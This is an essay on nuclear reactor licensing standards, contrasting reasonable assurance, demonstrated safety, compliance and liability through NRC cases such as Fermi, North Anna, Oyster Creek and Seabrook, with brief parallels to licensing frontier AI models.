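# Reasonable assurance versus demonstrated safety as a licensing standard for high-risk technologies

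## What separates reasonable assurance from demonstrated safety?

Reasonable assurance and demonstrated safety are two standards a regulator can use to decide whether to permit a dangerous technology. Under reasonable assurance, the regulator grants permission once it has well-founded confidence that the technology is safe, without requiring certainty or proof. Under demonstrated safety, the applicant must show by evidence, before getting permission, that the risk is below a stated level. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses American reactors, looks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", where adequate protection is the level of public safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024) calls this the basis of all the agency's reactor licensing. Lawmakers now face the same choice over frontier AI models,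 meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

A licence here means an official decision required before anyone may run a plant or release a product or model. For a reactor, NRC staff review the design's safety, its environmental effects and the applicant's finances, outsiders can contest the application at a hearing, and the commissioners then vote. According to Lutz and White, the vote depends on whether the reactor can operate safely and in compliance with NRC regulations, and the commissioners may attach conditions. Safety and compliance are different tests, and many of the problems arise when an applicant passes one but falls slightly short on the other.

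### What a licence adds to liability

A society can also let people build what they like and make them pay for any harm they cause. Under the negligence rule, a court decides after an accident whether the party took reasonable care, the precautions a prudent party would have taken. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and rules imposed beforehand: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. On Shavell's analysis, liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation.

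Inability to pay is the most important of these for a reactor. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The utility can lose only what it has, so it treats a loss in the billions as a loss of $100 million.

Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would cost $5 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and that a safety system costing $1 million a year would halve that chance. The system is worth having because it spares the public an expected $2.5 million a year. Now suppose the company is strictly liable, so that it owes damages for any accident however careful it was. A company with only $100 million to lose would save itself just $50,000 a year by installing the system, so it won't install it. Its assets would have to exceed $2 billion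 before the system paid for itself. Negligence gives a stronger incentive because a company that takes proper care owes no damages. The system then pays for itself from $1 billion in assets upwards, but the $100 million company still won't install it. Shavell derives the general result that below some level of assets, neither rule produces the right amount of care. Insurance does not reliably solve the problem, since a company with few assets that bought full cover would be paying premiums for losses it would otherwise never bear.

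A regulator ordinarily checks compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas a court examines care only after harm has occurred (Shavell 2012). Shavell counts this in favour of negligence, which is cheaper to enforce and lets the court look at conduct in more detail. But for a plant whose worst accident might come once in a thousand years, waiting for harm could mean that nobody examines the precautions until they have failed.

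In Shavell's (1984) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the regulator knows too little about the risk and the threat of lawsuits is too weak, and using both regulation and liability generally works better than using either alone. Courts also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits deter useful activity, so complying with standards set in advance should sometimes shield a firm from liability entirely. Where a licence provides that shield, courts can't catch the regulator's errors, so it matters a great deal how sure the regulator had to be before granting it.

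### Four questions inside "safe enough"

In the NRC's *Discussion on Safety and Compliance* (1997), the commissioners approved two short definitions. An activity counts as safe, in practice, if people judge its perceived risks acceptable; compliance simply means meeting the applicable requirements. A licensing decision needs two further distinctions, which gives four questions in all:

1. **Tolerated risk.** How much danger may remain? The answer can be a phrase ("no undue risk") or a number, such as one serious release of radioactivity per 100,000 years of operation.
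2. **Confidence.** How sure must the regulator be that the risk is no higher than that?
3. **Compliance.** How many of the listed requirements must the applicant meet?
4. **Burden of proof.** Who loses if the evidence does not settle the matter?

People most easily confuse tolerated risk with confidence. Two reactors can have the same estimated risk even though one estimate rests on decades of operating records and the other on a computer model of an untried design. A regulator can be strict about how much risk it tolerates without being strict about how firm the estimate must be, or the reverse. An NRC memorandum tells staff working on new reactors to rest their findings on reasonable assurance, "not on absolute certainty or risk avoidance". That phrase covers both questions, since certainty is a degree of confidence and risk avoidance is an attitude to how much danger may remain.

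When a plant meets the NRC's requirements, the agency only presumes that the public is adequately protected. New information can reveal an unforeseen hazard that the rules don't cover, and the agency can then impose further requirements. It can also let a plant keep running despite a violation that adds little risk, though it considers whether the violation is part of a pattern. The commissioners conceded that some requirements matter more than others, and that any with no safety benefit should be eliminated.

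That presumption also shifts the burden of proof. Under the practice the NRC (1999) described, staff deny a request to amend a licence if it fails the requirements on which the plant's design is based, and normally approve it if it meets them. If staff suspect an unusual danger even though the request meets the requirements, they must show that protection is inadequate or that extra conditions are justified.

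A dispute over the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey illustrates both the burden of proof and the level of confidence required. The owner, AmerGen, wanted to renew the plant's licence for twenty years. In the 1980s, workers had found corrosion in the steel shell around the reactor, and citizens' groups argued that AmerGen did not plan to measure the shell's thickness often enough. After a two-day hearing, the NRC (2007) licensing board found that AmerGen "has demonstrated" that its schedule of ultrasonic measurements, with the rest of its maintenance programme, "provides reasonable assurance" of the necessary safety margin. The two terms are compatible because "demonstrated" refers to AmerGen's burden of proof and "reasonable assurance" to the level of confidence it had to establish.

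The objectors also had to get their challenges admitted. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2009), in which the commissioners let the decision stand, the board had split the groups' complaint into seven challenges and admitted one. It rejected the others largely because they relied on information that was not new. The applicant therefore carried the burden at the hearing only on the admitted challenge.

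The four standards that recur in these debates answer the four questions differently.

| Standard | Tolerated risk | Confidence before use | Listed requirements | Who loses if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | No undue risk, often without a number | Well-founded, short of certainty | Those that matter to safety; a minor gap can stand | The applicant; the regulator, once the applicant complies |
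| Demonstrated safety | Below a stated level | High, on evidence | Relevant only as evidence about the risk | The applicant |
| Near-full compliance | Whatever level the rules imply | High about compliance, not about risk | All or almost all | The applicant |
| Reasonable care | What remains after a prudent party's precautions | None | At most a guide to prudence | The injured party, in court |

Advocates of demonstrated safety often want near-full compliance too, and perhaps they should, but the table lists the two separately because an applicant can satisfy either without the other. Reasonable assurance and reasonable care sound similar but differ in almost every column. Amendments to California's SB 1047, a 2024 frontier AI bill, replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care.

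### One plant, four answers

A hypothetical reactor meets 18 of its 20 requirements. It misses one because the certificates are missing for six technicians who finished their training courses. It misses the other because its backup cooling pump has never run at full flow. The pump passed a factory test at a lower flow, and on that basis the engineers estimate a 90% chance that it will work. The risk of a serious release is 1 in 200,000 a year if the pump works and 1 in 20,000 if it fails. The regulator's limit is 1 in 100,000.

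Under near-full compliance, the regulator counts the requirements a plant meets. If it requires 19 out of 20, it refuses the licence, and the operator's easiest remedy is to find the missing certificates. That raises the count to 19 and wins the licence, but the pump is still untested and the risk of a release is unchanged. If the regulator requires all 20, it catches the untested pump, but it would also refuse a licence to a plant with a perfect pump and six missing certificates.

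A regulator applying demonstrated safety can ignore the certificates because the technicians did take the courses. The pump is harder to judge because weighting the two cases by their chances gives an average risk of about 1 in 105,000 a year, just inside the limit, but there is one chance in ten that the true risk is five times the limit. A regulator that wants 95 per cent confidence that the limit is met would refuse a licence until the pump has run at full flow, while one that considers only the average would grant it. Advocates of demonstrated safety do not always notice that they must specify how sure the regulator has to be, as well as the level of risk, to settle the decision.

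Under reasonable assurance, the certificates matter little unless they turn out to be one of many lapses. The decision on the pump depends on whether a nine-in-ten chance amounts to well-founded confidence. One careful regulator might accept the factory test, another might grant a conditional licence limited to low power until the operator has tested the pump, and a third might refuse. The NRC's own practice varies, because the discretion it described in 1997 concerns plants already in operation, whereas its staff deny an amendment request that misses the design requirements. The NRC could therefore tolerate the pump in a running plant but deny a request for a change involving the same pump.

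Under a standard of reasonable care, the plant starts up before any court decides whether the operator should have tested the pump. A court will consider that question only if there is an accident, and the victims will then have to persuade it that a prudent operator would have tested the pump first.

Shifting the burden of proof can change whether the plant is allowed to open, even if the plant itself stays the same. Suppose the factory has lost the pump's test report and nobody can estimate how reliable the pump is. The plant stays shut if the applicant must prove it is safe, but opens if the regulator must prove it is dangerous.

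### What auditors mean by reasonable assurance

In accounting, "reasonable assurance" concerns the risk that an auditor is wrong, not the risk of an accident such as a reactor leak. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issues the *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 Revised*, and national bodies adopt its text. The standard governs checks on matters other than past financial statements, such as a company's statement that it has complied with a law. In the version that appears as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), an auditor gives reasonable assurance after gathering enough evidence to reduce "engagement risk" to an acceptably low level. Engagement risk is the chance that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion about a statement containing a material error.

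An auditor who gives reasonable assurance states a positive conclusion that the statement meets the criteria in all material respects. For "limited assurance", the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came up that suggested a material error. The auditor must state in the report that this level of assurance is substantially lower. Even reasonable assurance is not absolute, because auditors test samples, rely on judgement and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive.

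The operator of the invented plant might write a plan to test every backup pump within ten years, then declare that it is following the plan. An auditor who checks the logs and finds the tests on schedule can give reasonable assurance that the declaration is correct. Even if it is correct, a pump may still fail the next day. An audit of an AI company against its own safety plan would have the same limit. It could establish with high confidence that the company followed the plan, without anyone having judged whether the model is safe.

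Auditors do have some protection against empty plans. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants text requires criteria to be relevant, complete and neutral, and excludes vague descriptions of expectations, so an auditor could reject a plan that left out what its readers needed to know. This protection is limited, because an auditor may also report on a single aspect of a subject. Under the same text, criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other, so extra checking cannot make up for poor criteria.

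### Whether the standard has any content

Critics' best argument against reasonable assurance in licensing is that it can leave unsettled what the regulator must be confident of and what would be enough. Early American reactor licensing sometimes had this problem. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes how the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, licensed reactors case by case, largely on its staff's judgement of whether each applicant met broad qualitative requirements. Such a system makes it hard for a rejected applicant to know what it failed to show, or for people living near an approved plant to know what its operator showed.

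The central question is whether a licence can rest on a defined standard of confidence, or whether any standard short of near-full compliance is empty. Those who think it is empty can point to the pump, where three careful regulators applying "reasonable assurance" might reach three different decisions. A full list of requirements at least lets an outsider check the result. Defenders can point to the certificates, which would have won the plant its licence under a bar of 19 without making anyone safer. They can also cite the NRC's admission that a plant can meet every rule and still face a hazard that the rules missed. But defenders still have to say, before an application arrives, what would make nine chances in ten enough or not enough.

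## How did nuclear licensing come to rest on reasonable assurance?

Congress never specified how sure a reactor regulator must be. Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires an applicant to supply the information the regulator needs to find that a plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Another section bars any licence that would be "inimical" to that health and safety. Neither states a level of risk or confidence. The phrase "reasonable assurance" came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave that work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Writing for a federal appeals court in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Van Pelt (1976) observed that the agency had consistently read the demand for adequate protection as a demand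 for reasonable assurance of it.

The AEC chose that reading partly because it knew too little to adopt a stricter one. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), there was little experience to show how radiation would change reactor materials, how long steel would last under stress, or how to limit exposure in a large accident. Companies were also proposing several types of reactor, which helps explain why the agency licensed them case by case. In 1956 C. Rogers McCullough, chairman of the agency's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

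The 1954 Act also made the AEC responsible for both safety and the growth of commercial nuclear power, at a time when American officials feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that unnecessary regulation could stop the technology before it could develop. Walker and Wellock conclude that the agency considered promotion a more immediate concern than safety, though not a more important one. A standard short of proof suited an agency in that position, so how the AEC applied it deserves close scrutiny, although possibly no one could have met a stricter standard in 1955.

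### What the regulator must find

A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating licence to load fuel and run it. Part 50 of the NRC's regulations lists the findings the agency must make before issuing either one.

Section 50.35(a) lets the NRC issue a construction permit before the design is complete. The applicant must describe the design and its main safety features, defer only what can reasonably wait, and have a research programme for any safety feature that still needs development. The NRC must have reasonable assurance that the open safety questions will be resolved before construction is due to finish, and that the applicant can build and run the plant at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public".

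Section 50.57(a), on operating licences, covers compliance as well as safety. The NRC must find that the builder has substantially completed the plant in line with the permit, the Act and the rules, and that the plant will operate in conformity with them. It must have reasonable assurance that operation won't endanger the public and that the operator will comply with the regulations. It must also make findings about the operator's competence and finances. An NRC (2009) order approving the transfer of a reactor licence shows how routine it has become to pair compliance with reasonable assurance. The staff stated that the application complied with the rules and, separately, that there was reasonable assurance about the activities to be authorised.

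An applicant can't formally make up for a shortfall in compliance with extra safety, or the reverse. In practice the NRC has some flexibility, since the plant need only be "substantially" complete and the NRC can attach conditions to the license. Another rule also requires a finding on emergency planning, and the NRC can license low-power operation before it has made every finding required for full power.

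### The reactor near Detroit

The two-step procedure reached the Supreme Court because of a reactor on Lake Erie. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build what became known as the Fermi reactor, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from the centre of Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more fuel than it consumes, and engineers knew much less about it than about water-cooled reactors. The advisory committee reported privately that it had too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It also doubted that the company could settle the question on its planned schedule and urged the AEC to expand its experiments with breeders.

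The AEC's staff were more optimistic because the company had agreed to carry out tests. In August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional" to make clear that the company would have to resolve the doubts before it could operate. Explaining the majority's thinking, Commissioner Harold Vance said the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied that reasonable safety requirements had been met, and that it might be some time before anyone could obtain reasonable assurance. But waiting might delay a very important programme, and he thought the chances were very good that the questions would be resolved. On his account, the commissioners did not yet have reasonable assurance that the reactor was safe but were confident that they would get it.

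Members of Congress were furious, partly because the AEC's chairman had told them he planned to attend the groundbreaking while the application was still under review. In 1957 they made the advisory committee a statutory body, ordered it to publish its reports on licensing cases and required public hearings on every reactor application. These reforms were part of the Price-Anderson Act, in which the government agreed to provide $500 million of accident insurance on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer. The government cover would help pay for accidents that operators could not afford, but it also left more of the cost with taxpayers, which made the decision to license a reactor more important.

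Three labour unions opposed the permit. After long hearings the AEC upheld it, finding reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk. The AEC also conceded that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could operate without a credible possibility of releasing large quantities of radioactive material. The appeals court in Washington set the permit aside. The law review note *Atomic Energy Law* reported the decision under the heading of "substantial legal restrictions" on private reactors, but the restrictions did not last.

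In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure in which a company would get a permit, build its plant and then ask for permission to run it. The AEC could rely on reasonable assurance about the general type of reactor when it issued the construction permit, but it had to make a positive finding that the plant would provide adequate protection before allowing it to operate. The majority deferred to the agency's reading of the Act, as courts usually do when an agency must put a new statute into practice. It did not require "compelling reasons" for building near a large city, and it would not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers when deciding on the operating licence.

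Reasonable assurance applied at both steps. The permit itself required the final design to provide "reasonable assurance" that operation would not endanger the public. At the first step, the AEC had to be confident about a kind of reactor and the prospects of solving its problems, and at the second, about a finished design. Van Pelt would later cite the case as the Supreme Court's approval of reading adequate protection as reasonable assurance. That description is fair, but the dispute the Court resolved was mainly about when the AEC had to make its safety finding, and much less about how sure it had to be.

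Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, argued in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio & Machine Workers* that the AEC had to make the safety finding before construction or not at all. He pointed out that the section on construction permits has no safety standard of its own and treats a permit as a licence for most purposes. He also relied on an exchange in the Senate. Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment to stop the AEC issuing permits before it had completed the licensing procedures, but withdrew it after the senator in charge of the bill assured him that a permit and a licence were "the same thing".

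The statutory text fits the majority's reading better than Douglas's. "Adequate protection" appears in a sentence about applications for licences "to operate". The section on permits makes the final licence depend on a finding that the plant will operate in conformity with the Act, so the safety requirement would apply at that stage. Humphrey's exchange supports Douglas more than the text does, since it suggests that at least one senator gave up a safeguard because he believed the bill already contained it.

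Douglas also made a practical argument that does not depend on the text. Once a company has spent millions on a plant, he wrote, the momentum is on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" A regulator may therefore accept a finished plant whose design it would have refused before construction. The appeals court considered this argument again in 1979, in a case about a plant in Porter County, Indiana. It allowed that the fear might have practical force in some instances, but said that a court could not presume that officials would betray their duty. That position is hard to fault as law, but it is of very little use to the public as a prediction of how officials behave when a finished plant is waiting for its licence.

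### Assurance without proof beyond doubt

Three cases in the mid-1970s established that the regulator did not have to eliminate doubt. One concerned the AEC's interim rules for emergency core cooling systems, which keep nuclear fuel from overheating when a reactor loses its normal coolant. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the rules were inadequate and wanted twenty reactors shut down or held to lower power. The AEC refused, but conceded that it could not claim assurance "as an absolute". The D.C. Circuit (1975) quoted that concession and upheld the refusal (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1975).

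Later that year the same court considered the Maine Yankee reactor near Wiscasset, Maine. According to Christensen (1975), who wrote the opinion, the objectors claimed that the AEC had neither made the findings the Act required nor gathered enough evidence for them. No one disputed that the plant would release some radioactive gas in normal operation. According to *Citizens for Safe Power v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the AEC's findings relied heavily on compliance: the plant was substantially complete, it would operate in conformity with the Act and the rules, and there was reasonable assurance that the operator would follow the regulations. The court let the licence stand. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), the evidence gave reasonable assurance about the small amount the plant would add to background radiation. An objector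 had to show more than uncertainty about the effects of a low dose.

The North Anna case raised a sharper question about proof. Virginia Electric and Power Company was building two reactors in Louisa County, Virginia, and had applied to build two more, when excavation exposed a geological fault under the site. The regulator ordered the company to show why all work should not stop pending a study. Under its siting rules, the issue was whether the fault was "capable". A fault is capable if it has moved near the surface at least once in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000, if instrument records connect it to noticeable earthquakes, or if it is linked to another capable fault.

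After a twelve-day hearing, the licensing board concluded that the fault was not capable. The best evidence was the saprolite, a fragile layer of weathered rock that the fault passed through. Any movement since the layer formed would have damaged it, and microscopic study found no damage. The layer was more than 500,000 years old by the most cautious dating. Minerals in cracks that cut across the fault were at least 250 million years old, which suggested that the fault had been still for far longer. A soil study supported the same conclusion, though the board trusted it least of the three.

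The objectors argued that reasonable assurance meant proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the company had to use instruments to rule out earthquakes on the fault. The court rejected both claims. The Environmental Law Reporter's *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976) reports the court's reasoning that the regulations would have stated the criminal standard if they had been intended to set it. The court also found that the Act did not require a site free of all risk, and that a "reasonable investigation" of earthquakes was enough.

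North Anna established that the regulator did not need proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but the case is weaker authority than it looks. The court also found that the saprolite studies had proved the fault inactive beyond a reasonable doubt, so the company would have won even under the objectors' standard. The court left open how much proof was enough, declining to decide whether reasonable assurance required even a clear preponderance of the evidence.

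### Cost and the safety goals

The NRC can license a plant despite some doubt about its safety, but it cannot accept less than adequate protection to save money. The D.C. Circuit set this limit in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), when it struck down the NRC's rule on ordering changes to existing plants. The rule had left room for the NRC to weigh cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The court held that the NRC could consider cost only when requiring more than adequate protection.

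The ruling therefore made the limit of adequate protection very important, but didn't say where to draw it. Suppose the NRC's staff want a $30 million change to an old plant. If the plant falls short of adequate protection without the change, the owner must pay for it or shut down, even if the money would save more lives elsewhere. If the plant is already adequately protected, the staff must show that the improvement justifies the expense. A commission reluctant to impose that expense could still describe the existing protection as adequate.

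The NRC had published numbers that might have set the threshold for reasonable assurance. Under its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying of cancer. If other accidents kill about 5 people in 10,000 each year, the first goal allows a risk of 5 in 10 million a year.

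But the Commission adopted the goals as policy for judging its requirements in general, not as a test for licensing individual plants. Calculating such small risks depends on guesses about rare failures and human error, so competent analysts can reach results that differ by a large factor. Even if the NRC made the goals binding, it would still have to decide how much confidence it needed in an applicant's estimate.

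### Oyster Creek and the missing percentage

Citizens' groups at Oyster Creek, a New Jersey plant with a corroded steel shell, argued that reasonable assurance required 95 per cent confidence that the shell would stay thick enough. They complained that the licensing board had instead accepted AmerGen's case on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely right than wrong. The NRC's commissioners rejected the groups' argument in *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC (License Renewal for Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station)* (2009). They wrote that reasonable assurance was not equivalent to 95 per cent "or any other percent", but rested on sound technical judgement of the particular case and on compliance with the regulations. AmerGen had to prove that compliance by a preponderance of the evidence.

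The shell's average thickness had to be at least 0.736 inch, and the lowest average the board relied on was 0.800 inch. If that figure had a standard error of 0.05 inch, a value invented here for illustration, the chance that the shell met the limit would be about 90 per cent, and AmerGen would win under the Commission's test but lose under the groups' test.

The finding at Oyster Creek was credible because the engineering had so much slack. Without that slack, a preponderance test would sound alarming, because 51 per cent is enough to meet it. A shell at the minimum thickness could bear twice the stress of the accident it had to survive. The board expected no significant new corrosion. Even at the highest rate it thought possible, 0.0035 inch a year, the shell would lose 0.014 inch in the four years between inspections and take about 18 years to use up its margin of 0.064 inch. In 2008 inspectors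 found a blister in the shell's protective coating, which dated from 1992, and AmerGen calculated that the steel underneath had lost 0.0034 inch.

Still, Judge Baratta of the licensing board, who joined the decision, disagreed with his colleagues about whether there was reasonable assurance that the shell would keep its full safety factor throughout the renewed licence. He wanted a more realistic model of the shell's condition. *NRC Decision Clears Way for Oyster Creek Nuclear Plant Renewal* (Leach, 2009) reports that the commissioners voted three to one against the groups. The commissioners also told NRC staff to examine more closely the structural analysis that AmerGen had promised. If experts can agree on nearly every fact and still disagree about reasonable assurance, the standard leaves something to personal judgement.

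### The charge that nobody can rebut it

The most thorough criticism of the standard came in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, in a note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* begins with the presumption, applied in licensing hearings, that a plant that meets the regulations is safe enough. An objector can overcome it only by showing that something particular to that plant casts doubt on the rules. The presumption is sensible because without it every hearing would reopen every regulation. But people who live near a plant may never have heard of the rulemaking that now binds them.

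Problems shared by many plants were even harder to raise. The NRC's staff could label such a problem "generic" and deal with it in separate proceedings while construction went on. When Congress told the agency in 1977 to make a plan for its unresolved safety issues, the staff sorted through more than a hundred and kept seventeen on the list. The staff could also approve a plant with an open problem on the grounds that future research was likely to solve it. If no objector had raised the point, the appeal board asked only whether the staff's justification was plausible. Courts deferred to the result. According to the note, these practices together turned a finding of reasonable assurance into an "irrebuttable presumption".

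Oyster Creek gives that charge some support. In 2007 Sandia National Laboratories published an NRC-commissioned study of the shell that used a more cautious assumption about its strength than General Electric's original analysis. The groups argued that on this basis the minimum average thickness should be about 0.844 inch, not the 0.800 the board had relied on, so by their figures the shell would have failed. The board declined to hear the argument because General Electric's assumption was not new information and the groups could have challenged it earlier. The NRC later said the Sandia study supported the conclusion that the shell met its safety factor, and perhaps it did. But the groups got a hearing only on how often AmerGen should check that the shell met the limit, not on whether the limit was right.

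"Irrebuttable" is nonetheless too strong. At Oyster Creek, AmerGen first offered to measure the shell once before the renewal began. While the groups were pressing their case, it offered to repeat the measurements every ten years, then to add a set after about four years, and finally to measure every four years throughout. The groups lost, but the inspection programme ended up much stricter than the one they had first challenged. AmerGen might have made these changes anyway, but the timing suggests that the hearing influenced them.

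Defenders of the standard reply that engineering judgement can't be reduced to a single number. The NRC took a similar view in its siting rules, stating that experience was too limited to write standards that would weigh every relevant factor against the others. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 1989, when the Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, this time over the rewritten rule on changes to plants. The court left adequate protection to case-by-case technical judgement instead of "a mechanical verbal formula or a set of objective standards", a passage the NRC later quoted in the Oyster Creek case.

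This reply answers the demand for a single percentage better than it answers the charge that the standard is empty. The NRC often uses numbers, such as 35,000 years for a fault at North Anna, and 0.736 inch and a safety factor of 2 for the shell at Oyster Creek. Objectors could test those figures, which are a large part of why the findings in both cases are believable. Where the agency has no such figures, as with the breeder near Detroit, an appeal to engineering judgement amounts to asking the public to trust the engineers. Even if a regulator can't easily combine everything into one number, it should still say in advance which measurements would count against approval.

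### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Pressure on the standard now comes from people who think the NRC asks for too much. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the Commission to revise its regulations wholesale and complete the final rules within eighteen months, by November 2026. It also called for decisions on new reactor applications within eighteen months. An executive order can't amend the Atomic Energy Act, so "adequate protection" remains the legal test unless Congress changes it. In June 2026 the government's online edition of Part 50, the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, still listed section 182 among its legal bases, with a notice that further amendments were coming.

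The order could change a great deal without changing those words, because it told the Commission to reconsider the assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk. That assumption dates back at least to 1946, when, according to Walker and Wellock, American radiation experts replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" because they no longer thought any quantity certifiably safe. If the NRC came to treat low doses as harmless, the estimated danger from normal operation of a plant like Maine Yankee would fall, even though its releases stayed the same. A future applicant could then offer reasonable assurance with less shielding or weaker controls.

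The other change is Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that Congress ordered in 2019, well before the executive order. The existing rules were developed mainly for water-cooled reactors and fit other designs poorly. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* proposes Part 53 as an optional alternative for new plants of any type, intended to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of operating plants. The agency estimated that the rules would save the industry and itself $54 million to $68 million if just one company applied. The staff had also drafted a version closer to the existing approach, but the commissioners dropped it and kept the one based on risk analysis.

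The proposal kept the level of safety and changed how an applicant would show it. Under Part 53 an applicant would rely more on calculating how often each kind of accident might happen and how bad it would be, and less on following rules written for a familiar design. That makes sense for a reactor the old rules don't fit, but it relies most on calculation for the designs with the shortest operating records, where calculation is least reliable. If the evidence on such a design is still incomplete when its eighteen months run out, the commissioners can refuse the application, or they can approve it in the belief that the open questions will be answered later, as Vance and his colleagues did in 1956.

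## What must an emergency plan show before a reactor may operate?

Until 1980, a company could get an American reactor licence without an approved plan for protecting people beyond the plant's boundary, although the NRC gave state and local governments a checklist for writing one. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area. Officials had to consider a wider evacuation while the plant's engineers were still unsure what was happening inside the reactor.

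The NRC proposed new emergency planning rules in September and December 1979 and issued the final version in 1980. Section 50.47 of its regulations now bars a full-power licence unless the agency finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Under "can and will", the agency must judge both whether the means exist, such as roads, sirens and buses, and whether people will act. The second became harder to establish when some governments refused to plan at all.

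### From the planning standards to the finding

*Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a federal appeals court opinion (Buckley, 1991), described how the NRC reached that finding. The applicant submits a plan for the site, together with the plans of state and local governments in two emergency planning zones. Within about ten miles of the reactor, people might be exposed to a passing cloud of radioactive material, so the plans there deal mainly with warning, evacuation and shelter. Out to about 50 miles, they aim to keep contaminated food from reaching people. The exact boundaries depend on the site.

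The plans must meet sixteen standards, which in shortened form require:

1. Clear responsibilities and enough staff for each organisation
2. Defined duties for the plant staff on shift
3. Arrangements for calling in outside help
4. A common scale for classifying emergencies
5. Means of notifying officials and warning the public early
6. Prompt communication among the responding organisations
7. Regular public information about what to do
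8. Adequate emergency facilities and equipment
9. Adequate methods of measuring and assessing a release
10. A range of protective actions for the public and emergency workers
11. Limits on emergency workers' exposure
12. Arrangements for medical services for "contaminated injured individuals"
13. General plans for recovery and for people's return
14. Periodic exercises and drills
15. Training for those who would respond
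16. Responsibility for keeping the plan up to date

None of the sixteen sets a maximum radiation dose or a maximum time for an evacuation.

The NRC reviews the plan for the site, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges whether the plans for the surrounding area are adequate and workable. In October 1988, for example, FEMA (1988) finished reviewing the plan for the Massachusetts communities near Seabrook, a plant on the New Hampshire coast. The NRC makes the final decision, but in a licensing hearing FEMA's finding creates a rebuttable presumption, so the board accepts it unless someone produces evidence that overcomes it.

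The rules in force at Seabrook also required plant staff and public officials to rehearse their response to a simulated accident within two years before full-power licensing. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit decided that the results of such exercises matter to the licensing decision, so the NRC must offer a hearing on them if someone requests one. Under NRC case law, however, an objector must allege a "fundamental flaw" in the plan, and a mistake during the exercise may not be enough.

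Seabrook's exercise in June 1988 shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. NRC inspectors reported that staff in the plant's emergency centres had failed to question a simulated release of more than 7,000 curies a second, even though the reactor core was still under water in the scenario. They listed this among several weaknesses but, after a further look, judged the staff's actions acceptable. The agency then refused to hear a challenge based on the weaknesses. The appeals court found the agency's explanation inadequate and sent the question back, but left Seabrook's licence in force. According to the NRC solicitor's account of the ruling (Cordes, 1991, *Litigation Report 1991-02*), the court expected a clean exercise in December 1990 to make the issue moot.

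The NRC decides whether there is reasonable assurance after it receives the plans, FEMA's finding and the exercise results. It can license operation at up to 5 per cent of full power based on the site plan alone. The 1980 rules also let the NRC shut down a running plant if significant deficiencies in the plant's emergency plans remained after four months.

### When a plan misses a standard

Section 50.47(c)(1), as first written, allowed the NRC to license a plant whose emergency plan failed one of the sixteen standards. Under the rule, failure "may result" in refusal, but the applicant, who bore the burden of proof, could try to show that the deficiency was not significant for that plant, that it had taken or would promptly take adequate interim measures to compensate, or that there were other compelling reasons to let the plant run.

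In the 1980 law that funded the NRC, Congress had also allowed for plans that did not fully meet the agency's standards. Buckley described the law as requiring a plan that either met those standards or gave reasonable assurance that public health and safety were not in danger.

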